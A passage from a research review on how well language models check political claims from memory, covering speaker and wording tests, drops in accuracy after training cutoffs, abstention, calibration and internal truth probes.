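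#### Changing the speaker

Recent studies have compared models' answers with and without a stated speaker, but two of them measured agreement rather than truth. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), models playing assigned personas read posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. When a post was attributed to the far-right leader Santiago Abascal, 25% of responses were less supportive than when the same post had no name, 10% were more supportive, and 65% didn't change. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), identifying the source only as "a person" or "an LLM" changed average agreement by less than 1%.

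The Spanish result shows that a name alone can change a model's answer, although it concerns support for a post rather than a verdict on a claim. Researchers could test this on PolitiFact claims by keeping the statement fixed and replacing "Viral image" with a senator's name. They would have to leave out statements such as "I said no to these big bank bailouts", whose truth depends on who is speaking.

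*Beyond Belief* (2026) comes closer to fact-checking. Three models rated the credibility of 490 false claims from fact-checkers' archives and 466 credible news items. The news items scored higher by 2.18, 2.09 and 2.43 points. These gaps barely changed (2.22, 2.07 and 2.43) when the researchers removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians. Speaker cues seem to have mattered little in this set, although the false claims and the news items also differed in format and source.

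#### Rewording and negating

Rewording a claim mainly tests whether a model depends on having seen the exact sentence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which used claims that combine text and images, five kinds of rewriting lowered the F1 score of Gemma 4 31B from 82.4% to between 79.8% and 81.4%. These small losses suggest the model rarely depended on the exact wording, but it could still have relied on having seen the same claims in different words.

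*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses a more demanding test on exam questions. It paraphrases each question and also replaces the names of its main subjects with descriptions. Applying this to the Daytona claim might change "Trump" to "the president who took office in 2017". Unlike masking, this leaves enough information to check the claim.

Negation is a good test for a bias towards one answer. A model that knows the driver did no burnouts should reject the original claim and accept its denial. Models sometimes fail this test even on simple facts. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

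#### Asking for the fact-check

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) took another approach, measuring how closely fact-checking articles written by six models resembled the published ones. Some of the model-written articles closely resembled fact-checks published in late 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, so a close resemblance doesn't by itself show that a model memorised the published article.

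In the four such cases the researchers examined, they found that a major reason was the claims' focus on older facts, which the models could already have known. A model can therefore write something close to the published article without having seen it. An exact PolitiFact label might be better evidence that a model remembers the verdict, especially if the model gives that label much more often for published claims than for similar unpublished ones.

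#### Using claims without a published verdict

A model can't remember a published verdict on a new claim. *CANDY* (2025), a test of Chinese misinformation, found that accuracy was 6.9% lower on average for claims the models couldn't have seen in training. In *Beyond Belief*, two models rated the credibility of both archived claims and newly generated content. The gap between their ratings of true and false items was smaller for the new content, by 1.80 points in one model and 1.48 in the other.

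Neither result measures leakage alone. New claims often concern new events, so the models lack the relevant facts as well as the verdicts. Generated falsehoods may be more believable than the ones fact-checkers choose. In the test by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored higher on claims made after its cutoff than on earlier ones, which would be surprising if stored verdicts were its main source of correct answers.

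A cleaner test would use new claims about old events. Researchers could write true and false statements that no fact-checker has rated about details of the 2020 Daytona 500, such as who won or what day the race finished. They could match these with published claims that are similarly plausible and concern events that were written about as much. If a model did much better on the published claims, the most likely explanation would be that it remembered the verdicts.

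## What happens when a claim concerns events after the training data ends?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned almost everything they know from text written before October 2021, so they should do worse on claims about later events. They clearly did in Global-Liar. Two studies of PolitiFact claims found no such drop, probably because PolitiFact's recent claims are mostly false and because a model can judge many of them from older facts. Later studies found large drops in newer models, but they differ on whether accuracy falls suddenly at the training cutoff or declines gradually over several years.

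### PolitiFact's own test of ChatGPT

In May 2023, PolitiFact used a free account to test ChatGPT on 40 claims that PolitiFact's staff had already rated, asking two questions about each claim. ChatGPT's answer matched PolitiFact's rating half the time. Otherwise, ChatGPT made a mistake, wouldn't answer or came to a different conclusion.

A score of half is about twice GPT-3.5's six-way score in Quelle and Bovet's test. With forty claims, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points, which isn't enough to explain the gap. Reporters reading a full answer may have graded more generously than a program that compares labels.

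The training cutoff directly caused some of the failures. ChatGPT confused a new bill from Florida governor Ron DeSantis with an old one. It also wrongly rated a claim about the RESTRICT Act, which PolitiFact had covered in April 2023, because it had no information about the bill. The DeSantis error may be harder for readers to notice, because an answer about the wrong bill can still contain accurate details.

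ChatGPT mentioned its September 2021 cutoff in almost every answer. Occasionally it gave the cutoff as a reason not to rate a claim about an earlier event. Refusals like these lower a model's score on old claims, which makes the cutoff look less important in a comparison of old and new claims.

Many other errors were unrelated to the cutoff. ChatGPT found the right figures for Permian Basin oil reserves but did the arithmetic wrong, and it missed a decade-old law that banned whole milk in schools. It also rejected the claim that George Washington had ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops, saying the vaccine didn't exist yet. PolitiFact had rated the claim Mostly True because Washington did order an earlier form of inoculation.

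ChatGPT also got some very recent claims right. In May 2023, PolitiFact checked a claim that NASA is a film studio and another that the numbers on streetlights are a secret code for mRNA vaccines. ChatGPT gave both the same rating as PolitiFact. Checking these claims requires no knowledge of events after 2021. A claim can be made years after the facts needed to check it became available, which complicates comparisons of claims from before and after a cutoff.

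PolitiFact didn't publish separate scores for older and newer claims, so its test shows how the cutoff can cause errors but not how often it does.

### Two studies without a drop and one with

According to Mirza and colleagues, Emma Hoes and her colleagues found that ChatGPT was similarly accurate on PolitiFact claims from before its training cutoff and claims from the ten months after it.

Quelle and Bovet found no sudden drop in accuracy after the training cutoff for either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Both models were more accurate on later PolitiFact claims, even without web search, and GPT-3.5 showed no decline after its cutoff on the study's multilingual claims. In a much larger test by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored higher on claims made after its cutoff than on earlier ones.

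Mirza and colleagues found the opposite with the Global-Liar dataset, which has the same mix of labels and regions before and after the training cutoff. All five model versions were clearly less accurate on the later statements. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had the largest drop and became less accurate than most of the others. The March snapshot of GPT-4 was far more accurate than a GPT-3.5 version that accepts longer prompts on the earlier statements, but the two did about equally well on the later ones.

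To estimate the size of the drop, Mirza and colleagues used logistic regression. This method works with the odds of a correct verdict, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the verdict is correct. Their model has the form

log(odds) = baseline + effect of model version + effect of region + effect of cutoff.

The odds of a correct verdict are about half as high for statements from after the cutoff as for earlier ones (the effect is about −0.69 in log-odds, and e<sup>−0.69</sup> ≈ 0.5).

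The statistical model's baseline case is the March version of GPT-4 checking statements from Asia-Pacific. Its estimated accuracy before the cutoff is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving those odds gives 2 to 1, or an accuracy of about 67%. The average accuracy of all five versions before the cutoff was 71%, which the same calculation lowers to about 56%.

The regression assumes that the cutoff has the same effect on every version, although accuracy fell further for the June version of GPT-4 than for the others. As with the regional differences, repeated answers to the same statement make the estimate look more precise than it is. If all the answers to each statement agreed, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −1.04 to −0.35. An accuracy of 80% would then fall to between 59% and 74%, so there would be a drop even in this worst case.

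Accuracy fell partly because the models answered "unclear" more often about claims from after the cutoff, and this test counts that answer as wrong. Quelle and Bovet apparently left abstentions out of their accuracy figures, so those figures wouldn't show whether their models also answered "uncertain" more often about recent claims.

### Could later training have filled the gap?

Quelle and Bovet suggest that training with human feedback may have taught the models about more recent events. GPT-4's training included a small amount of later material, which partly supports this suggestion. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much, and it says in its report that GPT-4 generally lacks knowledge of events after September 2021.

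Newer training text also can't explain why the studies disagree. Mirza and colleagues tested the same two model families in the same year, so their models should have had much the same newer text, but accuracy still fell.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured more directly what models know about recent events. They wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, choosing ones that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm then searched for dates at which the average grade changed abruptly.

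For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the algorithm found a break in September 2021, which is OpenAI's stated cutoff, and another in April 2022. The model averaged 1.40 before the first break and 0.44 over the whole test. If the questions are spread evenly over time, it averaged about 0.3 after September 2021. GPT-3.5 may therefore contain a little information about the following months, but far too little to keep its accuracy steady on claims that depend on news. The 2023 studies used older snapshots, which are unlikely to contain more.

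### Too few recent claims and a smoothed line

Quelle and Bovet don't report how many of their 3,000 PolitiFact claims date from after the training cutoff. Their sample contains about one in seven of the archive's claims. PolitiFact published roughly 2,000 fact-checks between October 2021 and mid-November 2022, so the sample probably includes fewer than 300 from that period, of which only about 40 would be on the true side.

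They also plot accuracy mainly as a yearly rolling average, which makes a sudden drop look gradual. If accuracy fell overnight from 80% to 67%, the average over the previous twelve months would be only about three points lower after three months and would take a year to reach 67%.

A fainter line in the same chart shows a three-month average, which would react faster but is very noisy. The sample averages fewer than 50 claims per quarter, so at 75% accuracy a typical quarterly score would be off by about six points by chance.

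Smoothing better explains the lack of a sudden drop than the continued rise in accuracy. After a year, a lasting loss of 13 points should be visible even in a yearly average. The multilingual results also count against the idea that there were too few recent claims. The multilingual collection has had a fairly steady rate of about 800 fact-checks a month since early 2019, so a good share of the claims should date from after September 2021.

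### A growing share of false claims

GPT-3.5 was much better at rejecting PolitiFact's false claims than at accepting its true ones. If the share of false claims grew over time, the model's accuracy would have risen even without better knowledge of recent events.

None of these studies reports PolitiFact's mix of labels by year, so the best available evidence is LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 claims that Pelrine and colleagues sorted by how much context each claim gave. They collected fact-checks from October 2021 to mid-November 2022 so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the verdicts in training. The last column shows how often GPT-4 chose the correct side for each label in Quelle and Bovet's test.

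| PolitiFact's label | Claims in LIAR-New | Share | GPT-4's accuracy in Quelle and Bovet's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 359 | 18% | 92% |
| False | 1,067 | 55% | 88% |
| Mostly False | 237 | 12% | 69% |
| Half True | 147 | 8% | 52% |
| Mostly True | 99 | 5% | 79% |
| True | 48 | 2% | 71% |

About 85% of these claims are on the false side. Pelrine and colleagues note that this differs greatly from LIAR, the older collection of PolitiFact claims. But LIAR's labels are fairly balanced by design, so the difference doesn't prove that PolitiFact's own mix changed that much.

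Quelle and Bovet drew equal numbers of claims for each label over the whole period, not for each year. The most recent part of their sample therefore probably contains far more false claims than true ones, and the earlier part slightly more true claims than false ones.

A higher share of false claims could hide a large drop in accuracy after the cutoff. At its average rates for true and false claims, GPT-3.5 would score 63.5% on a set that is half false and 78% on one that is 85% false. If the cutoff then halved its odds of being right, as in Global-Liar, it would score 64%, almost the same as on the half-false set. GPT-4 would rise from 75% to 81% and then fall to 67%, so part of the drop should still be visible.

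But if most of PolitiFact's claims were already false in 2019 or 2020, the changing mix of true and false claims would help explain why accuracy rose over the years, but not why it didn't fall after September 2021. To find out, researchers would need to plot accuracy separately for true and false claims. Global-Liar avoids the problem because both of its halves contain the same number of true and false claims.

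### New claims that depend on old facts

Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each claim in LIAR-New as true or false, without telling it who made the claim, and it was right 81.2% of the time. With the same prompt, it was right 66.5% of the time on the older claims in LIAR, so it appears to have done much better on events its training data hardly covered.

Most of that improvement comes from the mix of labels. A program that always answered "false" would score 85% on LIAR-New and beat GPT-4. The F1 scores are much closer, at 66.5 for LIAR and 68.8 for LIAR-New.

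The table above allows a better comparison. If GPT-4 had judged each label in LIAR-New as accurately as it did in Quelle and Bovet's test, where most claims predate the cutoff, it would have scored 82.8%. Its actual score was less than two points lower. The cutoff therefore seems to have reduced GPT-4's accuracy very little on PolitiFact claims from the first year after it.

That estimate is rough because the two tests differ in other ways. Quelle and Bovet gave GPT-4 the speaker and date and let it answer "uncertain", while Pelrine and colleagues did neither. Accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, and about as much on the model snapshot. When Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the same claims from 0 to 100 and split the scores at 50, its accuracy was only 71.3%. On LIAR, with the true-or-false prompt, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was 66.5% accurate and the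 June snapshot was 56.0% accurate.

Pelrine and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 used information about older events and facts from its training data, and perhaps made educated guesses about newer ones. Some of the new claims may also be old rumours that already appeared in that data.

RoBERTa-large, the smaller model that Pelrine and colleagues trained on LIAR, had an F1 score of 64.0 on LIAR-New, less than five points behind GPT-4. It dates from 2019, so its training data can't cover anything that happened in 2022. Training on PolitiFact's labels gave it an advantage over GPT-4, but much of LIAR-New must still be possible to judge from general knowledge or the style of the claim.

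Global-Liar offers less of this help. Its true statements and many of its false ones sound like ordinary news, so a model with no training data about the event has little basis for judging them. This difference between the claims, along with the mix of labels and the handling of abstentions, explains the disagreement better than hidden knowledge of recent events does.

New fact-checks are therefore a poor test of what a model knows about recent events unless researchers also record when the relevant facts became public. For example, a 2022 claim about a law passed in 2010 should be grouped with the old claims. None of the three studies sorted its claims by when the facts became public.

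### GPT-4o and claims from 2025

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in newer models. Their roughly 6,000 test claims come from existing collections of general-knowledge claims and from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. They compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. The models had no web search and could answer "unknown".

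GPT-4o's score fell from 70.07% to 48.74%. Yang and colleagues call these figures accuracy in their discussion but label them macro F1 in their table. The next table also includes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all verdicts are correct and 0 when they are no better than random guesses.

| Model | F1, before 2024 | F1, 2025 | Matthews coefficient, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
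|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 48.7 | −0.02 | 8% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9 | 45.4 | −0.07 | 8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4 | 48.5 | 0.00 | 11% | 29% |
| Qwen-Plus | 64.8 | 51.9 | 0.04 | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8 | 54.2 | 0.09 | 8% | 19% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 0.18 | 7% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9 | 64.4 | 0.29 | 6% | 9% |

GPT-4o's coefficient for 2025 is practically zero, so its verdicts on those claims had almost no relation to the truth. It abstained on 29% of them, which may account for part of the lower F1 score, depending on how Yang and colleagues scored "unknown", which they don't explain.

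The older and newer claims may also differ in type. The general-knowledge claims probably all count as older, while the 2025 claims came from fact-checkers and may mostly concern events. On all event claims, whatever their date, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 49.0 and a coefficient of zero, almost the same as on the 2025 claims. Either event claims are harder in general, or they are harder because so many of them are recent. Yang and colleagues don't break the results down by both date and type, so we can't tell which explanation is right from their table.

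The contrast with LIAR-New may partly come from how long after the cutoff the claims were made. The LIAR-New claims were at most about fourteen months past GPT-4's cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues list October 2023 as GPT-4o's official cutoff, so the 2025 claims were at least fourteen months past it. By then, more claims may have involved people, laws and disputes absent from the model's training data. The test leaves out claims from 2024, so it can't show when the decline began.

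### A sudden drop or a gradual decline?

Pęzik and colleagues found sharp breaks in most of the 35 models they tested. GPT-4o had a single break at the end of October 2023, close to its official cutoff. Its average grade was 1.46 out of 2 before the break, and afterwards it declined to answer 99% of the questions.

Other models had several breaks. Claude Sonnet 4, whose official cutoff is January 2025, averaged 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like these may correspond to different stages of training, such as a first round on text up to early 2023 and a later round with less data.

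That explanation is doubtful for the break in February 2023. Eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, all have their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. A change in the questions around that date, or in web data that all the models use, seems more likely. The later breaks vary much more between models and often match the official cutoffs, so they are better evidence of where the training text ends.

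The algorithm may also report sudden changes where the real change was gradual. Because it divides the timeline into periods with different average grades, it could split a steady two-year decline in a model's knowledge into two or three flat sections.

Two other studies do report slopes. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated more than 31,000 questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. They phrased the questions as predictions, such as whether a committee in Congress would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. The outcomes of events before a model's cutoff may be in its training data, but the model has to guess later outcomes from information about the past.

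Over the five years, average performance fell by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and by 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. The decline was smooth, which surprised Dai and colleagues. A changing mix of "yes" and "no" answers probably didn't cause it, because they asked for one question with each answer for every article. The decline also continued when the models could read retrieved news articles, so missing news may not be its only cause.

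*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decline is nearly linear. The researchers collected medical guidelines that a professional body had revised and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the changes. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong but plausible alternatives, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and GPT-4o 45%.

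All the models did worse the newer the guideline was, and none showed a sharp drop around its training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text because other writers have had less time to cite them. This fits the finding that models better recall facts that appear more often in training.

The evidence against a sudden drop is weaker than the evidence for a decline. The guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, with an average of only about 38 questions per year, so chance could hide a moderate drop. Guan and colleagues' statistical test checks whether accuracy tends to fall over time, and it could give a positive result for either a sudden drop or a gradual one. Doctors also often know about a treatment before a guideline recommends it, so a model may choose the right answer without having read the guideline.

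Whether accuracy drops suddenly or gradually after the training data ends probably depends on the kind of question. Nobody can work out the date of an actor's death in advance, so accuracy on such questions should drop sharply where the training text ends. A new medical recommendation or the outcome of a vote can be partly predicted from earlier knowledge, so accuracy should decline gradually as the world changes and that knowledge becomes less useful. Political claims include both kinds. The contents of a new bill cannot be worked out in advance either, but checking a claim that a familiar conspiracy theory is true hardly depends on the date.

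Because the decline is gradual, a model's memory may also be thin well before its official cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so training text that ends in September 2021 includes only a few weeks of reporting on events from that August. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model released in 2025, may be an extreme case. Its official cutoff is July 2024, according to Pęzik and colleagues, but its average grade had already fallen from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023.

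## Can the models tell when they do not know?

The models can only partly tell when they do not know. When checking news statements, GPT-4 tended to answer "unclear" on those it judged less well. But in a large multilingual test, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, and it wasn't clearly more likely to abstain on the kind of claim it got wrong most often. Most of the newer models in a 2026 test called real but unfamiliar papers fake instead of answering "uncertain". Researchers can also estimate whether a claim is true from the numbers a model computes internally, but so far this works little better than asking the model, and outsiders can't try it on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

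A model that lacks the knowledge to check many claims can still be useful if it abstains on those claims. Suppose a model correctly judges 60 of 100 claims from memory and guesses on the other 40, getting half of those right. It is 80% accurate, but a user can't tell which 20 verdicts are wrong. If it abstains on exactly the 40 claims it would have guessed on, all 60 remaining verdicts are right. If it abstains on 40 claims at random, the remaining verdicts are still 80% accurate on average, and the user loses about 32 correct ones.

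### Calibration

To abstain when it should, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers often test such measures for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

A useful checker has to be calibrated and also more confident about the claims it is more likely to get right. Suppose one model is 90% confident about ten claims and gets nine right, and is 60% confident about another ten and gets six right. A second model is 75% confident about all 20 claims and gets 15 right. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but only the first model's confidence helps anyone decide which verdicts to trust.

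If the second model were 90% confident about all 20 claims and still got 15 right, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In this example it would be 0.15.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four answer choices, then checked how often the choices in each probability range were correct. GPT-4 was well calibrated on this test before training with human feedback and clearly less so afterwards. OpenAI warns that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong in its predictions".

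This is only indirect evidence about fact-checking. An exam question has one right answer among four, while a political claim may be half true or too vague to judge. The test also measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, which ChatGPT users never see, rather than by what the model stated in words. Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful. If answers with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time and answers with 60% confidence are right 50% of the time, the model is overconfident, but its more confident answers are still more likely to be right.

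### Does an "unclear" option help?

Mirza and colleagues also ran their Global-Liar test without the "unclear" option. They concluded that forcing the models to give a verdict lowers performance, and that users should therefore treat "unclear" as a separate category.

Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it uses different statements for the two prompts. For each snapshot, they took the statements it had called "unclear" and scored the verdicts it gave on them when forced to give one. They compared these with its verdicts on all the other statements when it was free to answer "unclear". The statements a snapshot called "unclear" were probably harder for it, so it could have done worse on them even if forcing a verdict didn't reduce its accuracy.

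The number of correct forced verdicts can be calculated from the published F1 scores, which are for the label "true", and the counts of "unclear" statements. The last two columns below use this calculation for the 300 statements from before the training cutoff.

| Snapshot | F1, free verdicts | F1, forced verdicts | Free verdicts correct | Forced verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 202 of 234 (86%) | 55 of 66 (83%) |
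| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 87.0 | 53.7 | 200 of 240 (83%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 91.3 | 77.8 | 245 of 272 (90%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 90.7 | 72.5 | 224 of 246 (91%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |

All four snapshots were less accurate on the statements they had called "unclear", so they tended to abstain on harder statements. But the differences are much smaller than the F1 scores suggest, and for the March snapshots they could easily be due to chance.

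The most striking case is the March version of GPT-3.5, whose F1 score dropped by 30 points while its accuracy dropped by only 3. Only nine of the 66 statements it had called "unclear" were true. When forced to choose, it accepted eight of those nine and rejected 47 of the 57 false statements. The ten false statements it accepted lowered its F1 score sharply because so few of the statements were true. It could therefore judge most of the "unclear" statements correctly, whether from knowledge or from how plausible they sounded. One statement that at least one model called "unclear" was that the Russian government had made polygamy compulsory for men.

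Whether forcing a verdict is harmful overall depends on how much harm an error does. Where the March version of GPT-4 had given no verdict, forcing one produced 24 correct verdicts and 4 wrong ones, so it would be worthwhile unless a wrong verdict did more than six times as much harm as a correct one did good. For the June version, forcing produced 35 correct verdicts and 19 wrong ones, which lowers that threshold to less than two times. Seventeen of those 19 errors were on true news statements, and an experiment with headlines by DeVerna and colleagues showed that wrongly rejecting true news can do real damage.

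A fair test would compare both prompts on the same statements, including those the models did not label "unclear" when they had that option. Removing the option might change those verdicts too, but the published comparison does not cover this.

Pelrine and colleagues also found that GPT-4's uncertainty is somewhat informative. When they let it set aside claims it couldn't classify well, its results improved by 14 percentage points on LIAR and by 8 on LIAR-New. It set aside many of the claims that human readers had judged impossible to check as worded, so part of its uncertainty concerned the claim rather than its own knowledge. The gain again comes from dropping claims rather than judging the same ones better, as is intended with abstention.

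### When GPT-4o gives no verdict

The largest test of abstention covers more than 61,000 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. Saju and colleagues asked five models to label each claim "true" or "false", or to answer "no verdict" if they couldn't reach one. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims.

That accuracy must exclude claims without a verdict, since a model that judges only 57% of the claims can't get 73% of all the claims right. If the same is true of the other models, the last two columns of this table follow from the first two.

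| Model | Correct, among verdicts given | No verdict | Correct, among all claims | Wrong, among all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 10% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 26% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53% | 37% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o gave 10 fewer wrong verdicts per 100 claims than GPT-3.5, but also 16 fewer correct ones. Mixtral, an open model, abstained on more than a third of the claims and was still barely better than a coin toss on the rest, so frequent abstention doesn't make the remaining verdicts reliable.

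Vague wording probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4o's abstentions, because before the test Saju and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to remove claims that didn't contain enough information to check.

The models also did not consistently abstain more often on the type of claim they judged less accurately. Saju and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims into those stated as facts (40%) and opinions (60%). A manual check of 50 labels found two mistakes. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts. GPT-4o judged 65% of these correctly, compared with 79% of opinions, and the figures for GPT-3.5 were 58% and 77%. Models that could detect this weakness would have withheld more verdicts on claims stated as facts, but the share of missing verdicts had no clear or consistent relationship with the type of claim.

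Saju and colleagues suggest that the models respond to tone and plausibility, which help more with opinions than with facts. A different mix of true and false claims in the two groups could also explain part of the gap.

Features of the claim may be a better guide to when to trust a verdict. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 12.5% of the Dutch claims and 17.1% of the German ones, but on 46% of the Arabic ones and 49.9% of the Serbian ones. It was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% of those about health. Among combinations of features, the error rate was highest, at 67.6%, for Serbian claims about the economy or environment that dated from before 2019 and were stated as facts. It was only 5.2% for more recent opinions about health in German. Picking extremes from many combinations exaggerates the differences, but a newsroom could still use such error rates to decide which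 claims to send straight to a person.

### Citations the models had never seen

Models should find it easiest to recognise their ignorance when they have no information about a subject, such as a scientific paper published after their training ended. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this by asking twelve models whether bibliography entries were valid or fabricated. The models couldn't look anything up, but they could answer "uncertain".

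The valid entries in the main test describe papers from large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The fabricated ones contain errors such as authors from a different paper, a conference that doesn't exist or a slightly altered title. A further set of 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 tests the models near and beyond the training cutoff. The table shows how often seven of the models classified real papers as fabricated.

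| Model | Training cutoff | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 23% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7% | 7% |

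GPT-5.1 rejected 99% of the real papers from 2025, yet it answered "uncertain" for only 2% of all entries in the newer set. It treated a paper's absence from its memory as evidence of fabrication. ChatGPT had made a similar mistake with some of the true headlines in the test by DeVerna and colleagues.

More recent training helps only partly. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs about 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, rejected far fewer of the newer papers. But it still rejected 28% of the papers from 2024, which came out before its cutoff. Qwen3-235B has a later cutoff than either Gemini model and did worse than both. A model can fail to recall something that was in its training text, as the section on rare facts showed.

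The two Claude models did much better, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how developers train models to handle uncertainty. Alternatively, the Claude models may have already seen these papers. To check, the researchers gave three models the titles of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and venue. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers, Sonnet 10% and Opus 29%. Opus still accepted 84% of the papers it couldn't recall, so memory alone is unlikely to explain its result.

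Kim and colleagues read this as good calibration, but a model can accept an unfamiliar paper without recognising that it doesn't know it. Opus answered "uncertain" for only 1% of the 150 papers. It apparently relied on whether an entry looked genuine, which worked fairly well, since it also caught 72% of the fabricated entries in the newer set. Sonnet came closer to admitting that it didn't know, accepting half of the papers it couldn't recall and answering "uncertain" for about a quarter of them.

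On the older papers, the two Claude models had expected calibration errors of 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.1, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues regard anything above 0.2 as unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely rejected a real paper, but it missed more than half of the fabricated ones, and its confidence poorly predicted which of its verdicts were right.

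#### Reminding the models of their cutoff

Perhaps the models can recognise their ignorance but don't act on it unless someone asks them to. Kim and colleagues added a note to the prompt that reminded four models of their training cutoff and told them to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be too recent or they couldn't recall it with confidence. These are the shares of entries for which they then answered "uncertain":

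| Model | Older entries, usual prompt | Older entries, with reminder | Newer entries, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 53% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 9% | 49% |

Only Sonnet abstained on many newer entries while still judging most of the older ones. Of the real newer papers it judged, it wrongly rejected 10%, down from 19%. Qwen abstained on almost everything, and the reminder barely affected Gemini. GPT-5.1 abstained more on newer entries than on older ones, so it could partly tell them apart, but it also abstained on half of the papers it could have known.

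Political claims differ from citations because a model can often judge a new claim from older facts, but the evidence on claims is similar. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave verdicts on most of the 2025 claims, and those verdicts were no better than guesses. Yet it declined to answer almost all of Pęzik and colleagues' open questions about news after its cutoff. This may be because an open question requires a name or date that the model doesn't have, while it can always answer "false" to a claim.

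### Reading a truth score from inside the model

Some research suggests that a model can represent the right answer internally and still generate a wrong one. Several methods therefore examine the model's activations instead of its written answer. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token as the model reads a claim.

The simplest of these methods is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers run statements they know to be true or false through the model and train the probe to tell the two groups apart by their activations. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that such a probe could separate true statements from false ones with 60% to 80% accuracy. Another method, the Mass Mean Probe, averages the activations for true statements and for false ones, then checks where a new claim's activations fall along the line between the two averages.

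Probes often work badly on kinds of claim that differ from their training data. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine sets of claims and proposed a new one, INTRA, meant to work better on unfamiliar kinds of claim.

They scored the methods by ROC-AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that a method gives a randomly chosen false claim a worse score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect method scores 100 and random guessing scores 50, whatever the mix of true and false claims. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Mass Mean Probe scored 99.9 on simple statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", but only 57.4 on claims taken from longer texts written by another model.

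#### How INTRA works

INTRA runs the claim through the model and records the activations for every token at each middle layer. It then computes a truth score in three steps.

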